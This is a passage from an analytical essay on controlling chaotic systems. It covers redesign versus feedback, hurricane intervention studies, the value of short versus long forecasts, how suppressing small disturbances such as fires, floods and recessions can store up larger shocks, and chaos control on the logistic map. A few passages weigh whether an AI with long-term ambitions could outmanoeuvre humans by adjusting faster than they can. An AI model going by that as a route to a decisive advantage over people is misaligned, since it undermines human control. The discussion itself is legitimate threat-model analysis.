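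Redesign lengthens the horizon by changing the error growth rate or the shocks, without requiring continual measurement. Gwern's example is Kapitza's pendulum, an upside-down pendulum whose pivot shakes rapidly up and down. With a still pivot, the slightest disturbance would topple it. It stays upright if the pivot's top speed exceeds √(2gl), the speed a stone gains by falling the pendulum's length l under gravity g. For a ten-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves one centimetre either way, that takes about 22 shakes a second. The motor has to keep running, but it needs no measurements. In pinball, redesign would mean adding flippers, or opening the back of the machine and switching it to operator mode, one of several ways to cheat that Gwern lists.

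An agent can make its goals insensitive to what it can't predict, which doesn't lengthen its horizon but makes a long one unnecessary. If few people live on the coast, hurricanes are still as hard to forecast, but they do little damage wherever they land. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Stockfish doesn't need to predict the human's moves, since it can win against nearly all of them. The economists Millner and Heyen have modelled a related case, in which a planner who can make frequent adjustments has less need for long forecasts.

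An agent can combine these operations. Changing insurance policy, for example, redesigns where people live to make the agent's goal insensitive to the weather. But the thesis that an agent can extend its own horizon concerns only the first three operations. Insensitive goals support a different reply to Barak and Edelman, which is that a long-range plan may not need much long-range prediction.

### Systems without an affordable flipper

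Pinball shows that an agent can perform extremely well in an unpredictable system, but not that every such system has something like a flipper, a point where the agent can control the motion with little effort. Pinball machines have flippers because their designers wanted people to be able to play.

Hurricanes are a fair test, since von Neumann and Gwern both chose them. According to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), the American Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981, tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide from aircraft but never confirmed a reliable effect. The University of Miami's *Artificial ocean cooling to weaken hurricanes is futile, study finds* (2022) reports that cooling the sea to deprive storms of energy weakened simulated hurricanes by only 15 per cent, even over the largest area tested. That cooling required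 removing more than 100 times as much energy from the ocean as the United States consumed in 2019.

Feedback makes the problem look less hopeless. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, simulated a cyclone and gave a controller imperfect hourly measurements of it. Every hour for three days, the controller made a one-hour forecast and removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air where that would do most to weaken the storm, typically about 250 kilometres from its centre. The storm weakened in all but the most restrictive of six settings, each of which confined the interventions to fewer places than the last.

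Here frequent correction replaces a long forecast, as Gwern describes. The area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in earlier proposals for cooling the sea. But the controller had to remove vapour equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 per cent, and the places to treat moved as the storm developed. It also had wind measurements every ten kilometres, accurate to a tenth of a metre per second. Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this to a real storm.

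Steering a storm might take less effort than weakening it, because a small displacement near a fate boundary can send the storm out to sea. Zou and colleagues point out that the boundaries show where, when and in which direction to push. They found such a boundary in the forecast for Khanun issued on 27 July 2023, three days before the European weather centre's set of forecasts included any track towards Japan. But nobody has a way to move a storm, and only 61 of the 1,179 storms they examined had forecast tracks that clearly split. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050, more than 80 years after von Neumann expected weather control to be routine.

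An agent can currently do the most about hurricanes by changing where people live and how they build, and the least by acting on the storms themselves. A more capable agent might find a way to act on storms with less effort, and the simulations give some reason to look for one. Success would depend on the physics of storms as well as the agent's intelligence.

Pinball also has no opponent. Heninger notes that some ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and he guesses that the designers did this to put some chaos back into the game. The designers have to settle on such tricks before the machine leaves the factory, but a rival company or government can invent new ones as soon as it notices what the other side has come to rely on.

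## The view that frequent adjustment makes long forecasts less necessary

An agent that can't reshape its surroundings may still do well by changing its own plans often. A shopkeeper who reorders stock every week doesn't need to know what customers will want next year. On this view, the prediction horizon limits how far ahead a planner can see but has much less effect on how well the planner does.

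Professional planners often assume that they need long forecasts. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War, when some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. Statisticians found these forecasts no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

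Millner and Heyen (2021) argue in *Prediction* that people confuse being uncertain about the distant future with needing a forecast of it. The distant future eventually becomes the near future, and a planner who can still adjust then can use a short forecast instead. Gwern cites their model in his reply to Heninger, although the model's agent controls only its own choices.

### A planner chasing a moving target

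In each period the planner chooses a number X, such as a firm's output or the rate of a tax. The best choice for that period is θ, a target that moves for reasons the planner can't influence. The planner then bears a cost of

½(X − θ)² + ½c(X − X_old)²,

where X_old is the choice from the period before. The first term is the loss from being badly adapted to current conditions. The second is the cost of adjusting, and c sets how expensive adjustment is.

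Because the second term squares the change, moving ten units at once costs ten times as much as moving one unit in each of ten periods. For example, a firm can raise output slightly by paying overtime, but a large rise means hiring people and buying machinery. Early warning therefore helps the planner by allowing gradual changes. Millner and Heyen chose this kind of cost partly because it favours long forecasts, which makes their conclusion harder to reach.

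Before each period, the planner receives new forecasts of the target in every future period, so it gets a new forecast of the same target at each step as that period approaches. Forecasts one step ahead have accuracy q₁, forecasts two steps ahead have accuracy q₂, and so on, where accuracy is one divided by the variance of the error. Future costs are discounted by a factor β, slightly less than one, for each step.

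If μ₀ is the planner's current estimate of this period's target, μ₁ of the next period's, and so on, the best choice is

X = aX_old + b₀[μ₀ + (aβ)μ₁ + (aβ)²μ₂ + …].

Here a is the smaller solution of cβa² − (1 + c(1 + β))a + c = 0, and b₀ = a/c. The weights add up to one. As c rises and adjustment gets harder, a rises towards one, so the planner stays closer to the old choice and gives relatively more weight to later targets. With β at 0.95, a is 0.17 when c is 0.25 and 0.58 when c is 3. Millner and Heyen regard 3 as fairly large, since the variance of the planner's choices is then less than a tenth of the target's. Even then, the target ten steps ahead gets only about one four-hundredth of the weight of the present one.

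### What a forecasting system is worth

Leaving out terms that the forecasts don't affect, the value of the whole system of forecasts is

V = −½b₀ Σₜ βᵗ Σₖ (aβ)²ᵏ U(t, k),

where t runs from one upwards, k runs from zero upwards, and

U(t, k) = 1/(pₜ₊ₖ + qₖ₊₁ + … + qₖ₊ₜ).

U(t, k) is the planner's remaining uncertainty, at the decision t steps from now, about the target k steps after that decision. In the denominator, p is the accuracy of what the planner knew at the start, and the q terms are the accuracies of the forecasts that will have arrived by the time of the decision. For the target three steps from now, for example, the planner will have seen forecasts made three steps, two steps and one step ahead, so the denominator is p₃ + q₃ + q₂ + q₁.

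The factor (aβ)²ᵏ gives less weight to uncertainty about events long after the decision, and βᵗ gives less weight to later decisions. V is negative because uncertainty counts as a loss, and better forecasts bring it closer to zero.

The formula also shows why short forecasts can replace long ones. The accuracies are added together in the denominator, so raising q₁₀ helps little if q₁ to q₉ will have been added to the same sum by the time the event occurs.

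### A firm with one or two months' warning

Suppose a firm has the right number of workers for this month, but next month it will need either ten more or ten fewer, with equal odds. For simplicity, we ignore discounting and everything after next month. If the firm has no warning of which it will need, it keeps its present staff and loses ½ × 10² = 50.

A short warning arrives at the end of this month, just before the firm sets next month's staff. The firm then closes a fraction 1/(1 + c) of the gap, at a total cost of 50c/(1 + c). A long warning arrives a month earlier, so the firm can start hiring or firing at once and accept a slightly wrong number of workers this month. That lowers the cost to 50c(1 + c)/((1 + c)² + c).

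| Warning | Cost with cheap adjustment (c = 0.25) | Cost with expensive adjustment (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Short | 10 | 37.5 |
| Long | 8.6 | 31.6 |

When adjustment is cheap, the short warning saves 40 of the 41.4 that the long one would save. When adjustment is expensive, it saves 12.5 of 18.4, so the extra month of foresight matters more. But both warnings are worth less to the inflexible firm, because it can't do much about having the wrong number of workers. In this example, the short warning provides more than half of the long one's saving however high c goes.

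### How far ahead the planner wants to see

Millner and Heyen compared lead times in the full model by giving the planner an imaginary budget of accuracy to divide among them. They set the budget equal to the accuracy of the planner's initial knowledge about the present, and set β to 0.95. The planner put most of the budget into forecasts one to four steps ahead. Forecasts more than ten steps ahead got very little even when adjustment was very expensive, and this remained true when the planner's initial uncertainty rose quickly with distance.

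The budget measures only the benefit of accuracy, and an extra unit of accuracy probably takes more effort to gain at long range. Forecasters can often improve short forecasts by measuring the present better, but long forecasts may need new science. The horizon formula implies that this difference in effort is very large in a chaotic system.

In *Valuing predictability*, an earlier version of the work, Millner and Heyen (2017) applied the model to hurricanes. They compared the errors in forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks in 1970 and 2015 and estimated how much the improvement at each lead time had added to the total value. Errors fell most at long range, but for planners with c at 1 or less, much of the added value came from the smaller improvements in short forecasts. Improvements beyond 48 hours contributed significantly only when c was above about 4, and even then those beyond 96 hours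 contributed less than 15 per cent. The calculation discounts the future by only 5 per cent a year, so impatience can't explain a preference for tomorrow's forecast over one for five days ahead.

*Online Optimal Control with Linear Dynamics and Predictions* (Li, Chen and Li, 2019) found a similar pattern in controllers that know their upcoming costs exactly, but only for a limited window of steps. It proved that the performance gap between these controllers and one with perfect hindsight shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. If each extra step halves the gap, ten extra steps cut it about a thousandfold. The proof covers linear systems with fixed and known dynamics, so it doesn't apply to chaotic systems, which are nonlinear. It also assumes perfect forecasts inside the window, which *Online Optimization with Predictions and Switching Costs* (2018), a study of a closely related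 problem, says may be unrealistic.

### When long forecasts are worth more

The result can reverse when forecasts are weak compared with what the planner already knows. Short forecasts then leave most of the uncertainty in place, so they no longer make long ones redundant. For very weak forecasts, the value of a little extra accuracy m steps ahead, relative to the same improvement one step ahead, is approximately

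Rₘ = βᵐ⁻¹ × (1/φ)ᵐ⁻¹ × [1 − (a²β)ᵐ]/[1 − a²β].

The first factor is discounting. The second reflects the planner's greater initial uncertainty about the distant future, since a forecast adds more where the planner knows less. It depends on φ, which is at most one and is lower when initial knowledge fades faster with distance. The last factor is the benefit of starting to adjust early, which grows faster with m when adjustment is harder.

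If φ is no greater than β, uncertainty grows fast enough to outweigh discounting, and Rₘ keeps rising with distance. With φ at 0.9, β at 0.95 and c at 3, accuracy ten steps ahead is 2.4 times as valuable as accuracy one step ahead. If φ is greater than β, longer forecasts can still be more valuable, but only for a planner who is patient and inflexible enough. With φ at 1 and β at 0.95, a two-step forecast is more valuable than a one-step forecast once c passes about 0.4, and at c = 3 the three-step forecast is the most valuable. If β is below about 0.62, the one-step forecast is always the most valuable.

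Millner and Heyen also repeated the budget exercise with forecasts that added very little to the planner's initial knowledge, and the planner did move the budget towards longer lead times. They consider this case unrealistic because much of what planners know about the future comes from forecasts. That is reasonable for weather or inflation, but less convincing for a new technology or a war between new opponents, where nobody has a record of useful forecasts at any lead time.

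Distant events can also matter when adjustment is very difficult, even if the forecasts are good. For a planner who hardly discounts the future, the best policy gives substantial weight to targets up to roughly √c steps ahead when c, the penalty on adjustment, is large. Raising c from 100 to 10,000 therefore extends this range from about 10 steps to about 100.

### Plans that a planner can't revise

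In the model, the planner can always change course, and just as easily in either direction. But many important choices are hard or impossible to reverse. A government can't restore a species it has allowed to die out, and a company that publishes its trade secrets can't make them secret again.

Sometimes a planner can deal with irreversibility by waiting. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds. Building it now brings an average profit of 10. If the owner can wait a year, learn the factory's value and build only if it is 180, the average profit is 40, less whatever the delay costs. Arrow and the economist Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974 that keeping an option open has a value of its own when a choice can't be undone and more information is coming. A short forecast can then replace a long one, but only if nobody else takes the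 site during that year.

Long construction times are a harder problem for this view. The model assumes that a new choice takes effect immediately. If a power station takes ten years to build, a forecast of next year's demand is little help in deciding whether to start, although it may later help the government decide whether to cancel. Adjustment can replace foresight only when actions take effect within the prediction horizon.

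Millner and Heyen expect long forecasts to matter less when every change carries a fixed cost, because moving gradually then saves nothing. But a firm that pays a large sum to enter a new market needs to know whether demand will last long enough to repay it, so a long forecast could be valuable even if the firm gains nothing by starting early.

A planner making a single-shot decision has no second chance. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and can't change them when the weather turns out badly. A surprise attack is similar, and failure may leave the attacker unable to try anything else. The model's squared loss doesn't capture this, because the planner survives every mistake and can start correcting it in the next period.

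Millner and Heyen also limit their conclusions to planners too small to affect the uncertainties they face. They think the model suits a town adapting to climate change but not the whole world deciding how far to cut emissions. An agent close to a decisive strategic advantage would also be too large for the model, since its rivals would respond to each of its adjustments.

### An advantage for whoever adjusts faster

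If long forecasts are often of little use, a superhuman long-range forecaster is less useful than it seems, which supports Barak and Edelman's argument. Even if an AI could forecast several years further ahead than humans, people with good short-term AI could make up for much of the difference by revising their plans as events came closer.

The same result weakens the argument that chaos protects humans from an AI with long-term ambitions. Chaos rules out long forecasts, but an agent that reacts quickly may not need them. In the staffing example, a firm that can adjust cheaply bears a cost of 10 with only the short warning, while a firm whose adjustments are expensive bears 31.6 even with the long warning, which gives twice as much notice.

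The contest may therefore depend more on who can change course easily than on who can forecast furthest ahead. Barak and Edelman expect humans to have equally good short-range forecasts, but humans could still find it harder to adjust. To change course, a human-led company has to persuade its board, retrain its staff and renegotiate its contracts. An AI-run company might avoid some of this, though it would still have to deal with suppliers and regulators who move at human speed. Humans could also make adjustment easier by letting AI make more decisions without approval, but they would give up some control.

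Whether a ten-year plan can work this way depends on what the planner can observe along the way. In Millner and Heyen's model, the planner incurs a loss in every period when it is badly adapted, so it soon learns how well it is doing. A company can likewise follow its sales from month to month. Barak and Edelman have in mind plans whose quality nobody can judge until the end. Frequent adjustment helps much less with these plans, because the planner can't tell whether the last adjustment was an improvement.

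## The view that suppressing variation stores up larger surprises

Years of calm can mislead a planner about whether a policy is working. A fire service that puts out every small fire sees fewer fires, but dead wood may be building up that will fuel one too large to put out. On this view, an agent that removes small disturbances makes the world more predictable for a while but causes rarer, larger shocks later.

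Holling and Meffe (1996) made the best-known statement of the argument in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*. They argued that methods suited to simple, well-understood problems cause serious damage when managers apply them to complex natural systems. When managers narrow a system's natural range of variation, the system becomes less resilient, and shocks can then push it into crisis.

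In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) describes grasslands in east and south Africa where wild herds used to graze in intense bursts. The bursts favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the periods between them favoured more productive grasses that don't. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The land produced more in the short term, but the drought-resistant grasses declined, and a drought that the old grassland would have survived could now turn the land into scrub.

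In eastern Canada, foresters sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifers of their needles. The spraying kept trees alive and encouraged companies to build more pulp mills. But moderate infestation persisted over larger and larger areas of mature forest, and in the late 1970s an inventory showed there wouldn't be enough wood to supply the mills.

Holling and Meffe also describe agencies that stop research and monitoring once control seems to work and concentrate on making the control more efficient, while industries invest on the assumption that it will continue. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, calls the result lock-in, because people respond to each failure of control by demanding more control. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

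### A toy forest

Suppose the fuel in a forest grows by one unit a year, and a fire starts every five years on average and burns all the fuel. The average fire then burns five units. If a fire service puts out 90 per cent of fires before they spread, the fires that spread will come 50 years apart on average and burn an average of 50 units each.

| | No suppression | 90 per cent suppressed |
|---|---|---|
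| Chance of a fire next year | 20% | 2% |
| Average fire | 5 units | 50 units |
| Fires that burn 100 units or more | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 |
| Average amount burned per year | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Standard deviation of the amount burned per year | 2.8 units | 9.9 units |

Suppression has raised the accuracy of the forecast "no fire next year" from 80 to 98 per cent, but it has made the amount that will burn harder to predict. If p is the yearly chance of a fire, the standard deviation of the amount burned in a year is √(2(1 − p)/p), which rises as p falls.

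The average amount burned per year doesn't change, because all the fuel burns eventually. Average yearly damage doesn't change either if damage is proportional to the size of a fire, but it goes up elevenfold if damage rises with the square of the size.

These results depend on fuel growing without limit. If rot stops the build-up at 20 units, the average fire under suppression burns about 17 units, and the amount burned per year falls by about two-thirds. Suppression then offers a better trade-off, although fires are still more than three times as large as they would be without it.

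The service can also avoid the problem by removing fuel. If it clears the whole forest every five years, the yearly chance of a fire stays at 2 per cent and no fire can burn more than five units, but it has to keep clearing the forest indefinitely.

### Seventy-eight years without a large fire

Trees that survive a fire often carry a scar, which researchers can date from the tree's rings. In *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used scars from 1,240 trees in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico to count 102 large fires between 1508 and 1899, never more than 12 years apart. The next significant fire came 78 years later, in 1977. A forecast of no large fire next year would have been right about three times in four before 1900, and every year from 1900 to 1976.

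Since 1995, fires have killed nearly all the trees on about 61,000 hectares, a quarter of the landscape. Historically, patches burned this severely were generally smaller than 300 hectares, whereas a single fire in 2011 severely burned 43,500 hectares. Wion and colleagues tested whether patches as large as modern ones could have occurred in the past by placing simulated patches across the map. Every arrangement destroyed some of the sites where scarred trees had survived for centuries. If severe fires continue at the recent rate, only about a quarter of the forest that stood before 1995 will remain in 2115.

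Firefighting was only part of the reason fires became less common. After the railway reached New Mexico in 1879, millions of sheep and cattle ate the grass that had carried fires. Settlers had also disrupted Indigenous burning. The loss of many fire-resistant trees to logging and a long drought also contributed to the severe fires that followed. According to *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold*, differences in air dryness account for 56 per cent of the variation in the area burned across the western United States from 1984 to 2020.

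The wider fire record supports the idea that fuel has built up, but it doesn't separate the effects of fuel from those of drought. In 2020, a record modern year, fires burned 6 per cent of the sites in a network across North America, according to *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (2025). That matches the historical average and is far below the 29 per cent that burned in 1748. The severity of the fires, however, is unprecedented in many forests.

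Suppression can make the remaining fires more severe even if no fuel builds up. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated thousands of fires with and without firefighting, ignoring the effect of past fires on fuel. Crews can stop mild fires but not extreme ones, so the largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the area burned under the heaviest suppression, compared with 4 per cent with none. Suppression also more than doubled the average share of a fire that burned severely.

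The total area burned still fell, and firefighting in this model never makes a given fire larger. People see only the worst fires because crews have put out the others. The effect of suppression depends on which fires crews fight. Letting mild fires spread while fighting intense ones harder reduced the severely burned share by about 15 per cent compared with no suppression.

Some simulations are much more favourable to firefighting. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a study of Mediterranean landscapes, strong active suppression reduced the area burned by up to about 89 per cent. Long-term monitoring of the effects of suppression on real forests is still rare, according to *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* (2025), so nobody knows how often later fires cancel out earlier gains.

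### People who rely on the calm

Houses, not floodwater, accumulate behind a levee from year to year, because people who expect to stay dry build on land they would otherwise have avoided.

The economist Robert Lucas made the general point in 1976, in an argument now known as the Lucas critique. People act partly on what they expect, so a new policy can change the behaviour its designers relied on to predict its effects. In a standard example, unemployment has tended to be low when inflation is high. If a government tries to exploit this by raising inflation, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, and unemployment returns to its earlier level. The error growth rate and the shocks in the horizon formula therefore depend on other people's policies as well as the agent's, even when those people are not rivals but, for example, householders living behind a levee.

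In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) estimate that new levees in the United States raised the rate of house building by more than 50 per cent compared with unprotected areas. The effect lasted for decades, though it weakened over time.

Suppose a levee reduces the yearly chance of a flood from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and a flood destroys every house on the plain. With ten houses and no levee, the average loss is one house a year. If the levee leads people to build five more houses, the average loss falls to 0.15 houses a year, but the worst case rises from ten houses to fifteen. On these assumptions the levee is still well worth having, since the number of houses would have to grow tenfold to bring the average loss back to one house a year.

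Real levees can leave some people worse off even when they work well overall. The Sny levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming, according to researchers at UC Davis. Yet up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because a levee failure is so destructive.

Engineers built a levee on only one bank of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* compares two urban and two rural areas there. Population density rose more in the areas with stronger protection, and death rates in the 2017 floods were higher there. But four areas are too few to rule out other explanations.

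In the Netherlands, the same trade-off could develop over most of a century. *How an economic and financial perspective could guide transformational adaptation* (2025) describes what might happen if the Dutch keep strengthening their sea defences. The low-lying cities would probably continue to attract people and capital until 2100. Average yearly damage might hold steady while floods became less likely but more destructive.

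Governments can anticipate this response and limit it. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, compared thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use records. Building sped up more behind new levees than in the surrounding counties, but the difference later reversed. They think regulation may be the reason. In Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024), the planning researcher Miyuki Hino said that avoiding development in floodplains is "doable".

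But rules also create regularities that people rely on. American regulators draw a line around land with at least a 1 per cent yearly chance of flooding. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that 24 per cent of all developed land lies outside that line but within 250 metres of it, where some flood risk remains.

### Calm years in finance and politics

The economist Hyman Minsky thought that long periods of prosperity lead people to borrow in riskier ways. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) divides borrowers into three groups by what they can pay from their income. Suppose three firms each owe 100 at 5 per cent interest and must repay 10 of the loan this year.

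- A firm that earns 20 can pay both the interest and the repayment, which Minsky calls hedge finance.
- A firm that earns 8 can pay the interest but has to borrow again to make the repayment, which is speculative finance.
- A firm that earns 3 can't even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling something, which is Ponzi finance.

If the interest rate on their debts rises to 9 per cent, the firm that earns 8 can no longer pay its interest either. When many firms are in this position, they sell assets at the same time, prices collapse, and more firms get into trouble. An economy with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify shocks that an economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers would tend to absorb.

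Minsky claimed that prosperity moves an economy from the stable arrangement to the unstable one. *Minsky's moment* (2016) explains that when growth looks assured and few borrowers default, firms see little reason not to borrow more, and banks lower their lending standards. This can happen without an outside shock, whether the calm came from good policy or good luck.

The United States then went through something close to a test of this. In 2004 Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that the standard deviation of quarterly output growth had halved since the mid-1980s, and attributed much of the decline to better monetary policy. Other economists stressed smaller shocks or better inventory management. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 were short and mild. Household debt roughly doubled relative to income between the mid-1980s and 2007. In the crisis that followed, output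 fell by about 4 per cent, the deepest fall since the 1940s, and unemployment reached 10 per cent.

Palley (2009), in *A Theory of Minsky Super-Cycles and Financial Crises*, argues that Minsky's theory includes a long swing as well as the ordinary business cycle. On that reading, risky borrowing can continue to build up through several mild recessions, which could explain why two recessions didn't clear the debt.

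One country's history is weak evidence, but a broader study found a similar pattern. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) used data from 60 countries over about two centuries and found that unusually low stock-market volatility tends to come before rapid growth in lending, and that it makes a banking crisis more likely.

The American case doesn't show that stabilising an economy does more harm than good. Output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, when the government did much less to stop the collapse, and the decade after 2009 was calm again. Minsky himself thought government support had made the economy much less vulnerable to collapsing profits, though possibly more prone to inflation.

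In *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and the political economist Mark Blyth apply the argument to governments. According to Farnam Street's summary, *Suppressing Volatility*, they claim that artificially suppressing volatility tends to make a complex system extremely fragile while its risks remain invisible. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had held power for almost 30 years when 18 days of protest removed him. Italy had had more than 60 governments since the Second World War but remained a stable democracy.

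Taleb and Blyth also argue that variation carries information. A forecaster learns little about what Egyptians think of their president if the police prevent them from showing it. Suppressing variation therefore hides the evidence of danger while the danger grows.

The political version is the hardest to test. Nobody can measure public anger under a repressive government the way a forester measures fuel. North Korea's government has lasted since 1948, but if every calm country counts as fragile until it collapses, no observation could refute the theory.

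### When calm doesn't store up trouble

People have removed some kinds of variation without obviously causing larger surprises later. Smallpox used to kill in recurring epidemics, but nobody has caught it naturally since 1977. Air traffic controllers prevent mid-air collisions every day, and this doesn't lead to a larger crash later.

Whether suppressing variation leads to larger surprises later plausibly depends on whether the variation had been limiting a buildup. Small fires burn fuel, and mild recessions bankrupt some of the weakest borrowers, so preventing them lets fuel or debt build up. In contrast, when controllers keep two aircraft apart today, the aircraft are no more likely to collide tomorrow.

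The condition handles these cases well but misses others. Nothing dangerous accumulated in the African grasslands. The drought-resistant grasses were a defence that depended on bursts of grazing, and they declined without those bursts. Small floods near a river mainly keep people cautious. An agent therefore has to ask what the disturbances were doing besides draining a stock.

Smallpox is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Countries stopped routine vaccination after eliminating the disease, so most people born since have no immunity, and the number who could catch it has grown every year. Rimoin and colleagues (2010) found that cases of mpox, a related virus that the smallpox vaccine also protects against, had risen about twentyfold in part of the Democratic Republic of Congo since the 1980s.

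Smallpox itself has not returned because the only known stocks of the virus are in two secure laboratories. In the toy forest, this is like removing every source of ignition, so fuel can pile up but nothing sets it alight. If the fire service instead stopped only 99.9 per cent of ignitions, the average fire would burn 5,000 units.

People can come to depend on control even where no stock builds up. Designers can't always prevent this dependence, but they can choose what happens when the control fails. In August 2023, British air traffic software couldn't process one flight plan, and the failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers. Controllers let fewer aircraft fly, so there were delays but no crashes.

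Holling pointed to warm-blooded animals as a case where tight control lasts. Their bodies can survive a range of internal temperatures only about 20 degrees wide, compared with about 40 for cold-blooded land animals, so keeping a steady temperature reduces their resilience. It also takes about ten times as much energy. Birds and mammals have flourished anyway, because a steady temperature lets them stay active in many more places. Five overlapping mechanisms, such as sweating, regulate the temperature, and none of them has to work perfectly.

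An agent that understands a system well enough can often keep it calm without causing a larger shock later, by clearing the fuel or limiting the debt. The same applies to standards and institutions that reduce variation. To do this, the agent has to know what is accumulating. Foresters can measure the dead wood on a hillside, but before 2008 regulators didn't know how much mortgage risk banks had in total, because banks kept much of it in separate companies that didn't appear on their balance sheets.

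## What it takes to control a chaotic system

Physicists can measure nearly everything that matters about a simple chaotic system, such as a vibrating strip of metal. Since 1990 they have used such systems to find out how much they need to measure, and how much force they need to apply, to control chaos with feedback. Both amounts can be small, and one experiment kept a chaotic system moving regularly for more than two days. Nobody has shown that the same approach works on something as large as the weather, although a few simulations suggest that it might.

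### Holding the logistic map at one value

The logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), is simple enough to show the whole method. (The parameter r was written as α earlier.) At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic, and x jumps irregularly between about 0.1 and 0.98. But if x landed exactly on the fixed point 1 − 1/r, about 0.744, it would stay there forever, because that value is a solution of x = rx(1 − x).

In practice x never stays there, because the fixed point is unstable. The slope of the map at that point is 2 − r, or −1.9, so a small deviation becomes 1.9 times as large at the next step and changes sign. A deviation of one thousandth grows to nearly a tenth in seven steps.

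Most experimenters regarded this sensitivity as a nuisance until Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's *Controlling Chaos* (1990) showed how to exploit it. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles. Some, like the fixed point, repeat at every step, and others take two or more steps. The system eventually passes close to each of them. The method is to choose one cycle, wait until the system comes near it, and then keep it there by making small changes to a setting.

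On the map, suppose x is a small distance d from the fixed point and the controller changes r by Δr for one step. The next deviation is approximately

−1.9d + 0.19066Δr,

where 0.19066 is the value of x(1 − x) at the fixed point. This is zero when Δr is about 9.97 times d. The controller makes that correction only when x comes within 0.01 of the fixed point, so it never changes r by more than 0.1, or about 2.6 per cent. The rest of the time it leaves r at 3.9 and waits.

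For example, suppose x is 0.7486, which is 0.005 too high. Without correction, the next value would be 0.7340, almost twice as far off in the other direction. Raising r to 3.95 for that one step gives 0.7434, which is only 0.0002 too low. This error remains because the formula approximates the map as a straight line near the fixed point, while the map is actually curved. The next correction changes r by about 0.002 and leaves a deviation of less than a millionth, so keeping x near the fixed point from then on takes almost no change to r.

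The wait can be long. If x visited every part of its range equally often, it would come within 0.01 of the fixed point about once in 44 steps. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) shows that the average wait on a map like this is inversely proportional to the largest correction allowed, so making that limit ten times smaller makes the wait ten times longer. The controller can also steer the system towards the target instead of waiting. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reports a laboratory experiment in which small pushes rapidly brought a chaotic system to a chosen state.

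Ott and colleagues saw chaos as an advantage for anyone who wants one machine to do several jobs. A small change to a regular system shifts its motion only slightly, but a chaotic system has many cycles, and a controller can switch between them by pausing control and resuming it when the system comes near another cycle.

### Changing the setting for good

Lowering r to 2.8 moves the fixed point to 0.643 and changes the slope there to −0.8. Deviations now shrink by a fifth at each step, and x settles at the fixed point from any start between zero and one without a controller.

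| | Feedback control at r = 3.9 | Redesign at r = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at which x stays | 0.744 | 0.643 |
| Change to r | At most 0.1, adjusted at every step | 1.1, made once |
| Measurements | At every step | None |
| After a shock of 0.05 | x wanders until it happens to come close again | x returns by itself |
| After the agent stops attending | Chaos returns | x stays where it is |

Ott and colleagues assumed that large and possibly costly alterations were unavailable, and Boccaletti and colleagues dismiss a big change to r as uninteresting. Such a change is uninteresting to a physicist who wants to know what small corrections can do, but an agent that wants a predictable environment may well prefer it, if it has the resources to make it.

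Redesign restricts the choice of outcome. The fixed point is stable only when r lies between 1 and 3, which puts x below 0.667. An agent that needs x to stay at 0.744 has to keep using feedback. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the controller ran for 100 steps on a map with r at about 3.78, and the instability returned as soon as the controller stopped. In the example at r = 3.9, a leftover deviation of one millionth would take about 18 steps to grow to a tenth.

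### Sixty-four hours with a metal ribbon

William Ditto and colleagues were the first to make this method work in a laboratory, at the end of 1990. Their apparatus, as Boccaletti and colleagues describe it, was a ribbon of magnetic metal 10 centimetres long and 0.025 millimetres thick, clamped at its base. The ribbon's stiffness depends strongly on the magnetic field around it. A field that rose and fell about once every 1.2 seconds made the free end swing chaotically.

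The experimenters obtained everything they needed for the correction formula from measurements, without equations for the ribbon. They recorded its position once in each period of the field and used 2,350 of these readings to estimate where the fixed point was and how fast deviations from it grew. They then varied the steady part of the field slightly to see how far the fixed point moved.

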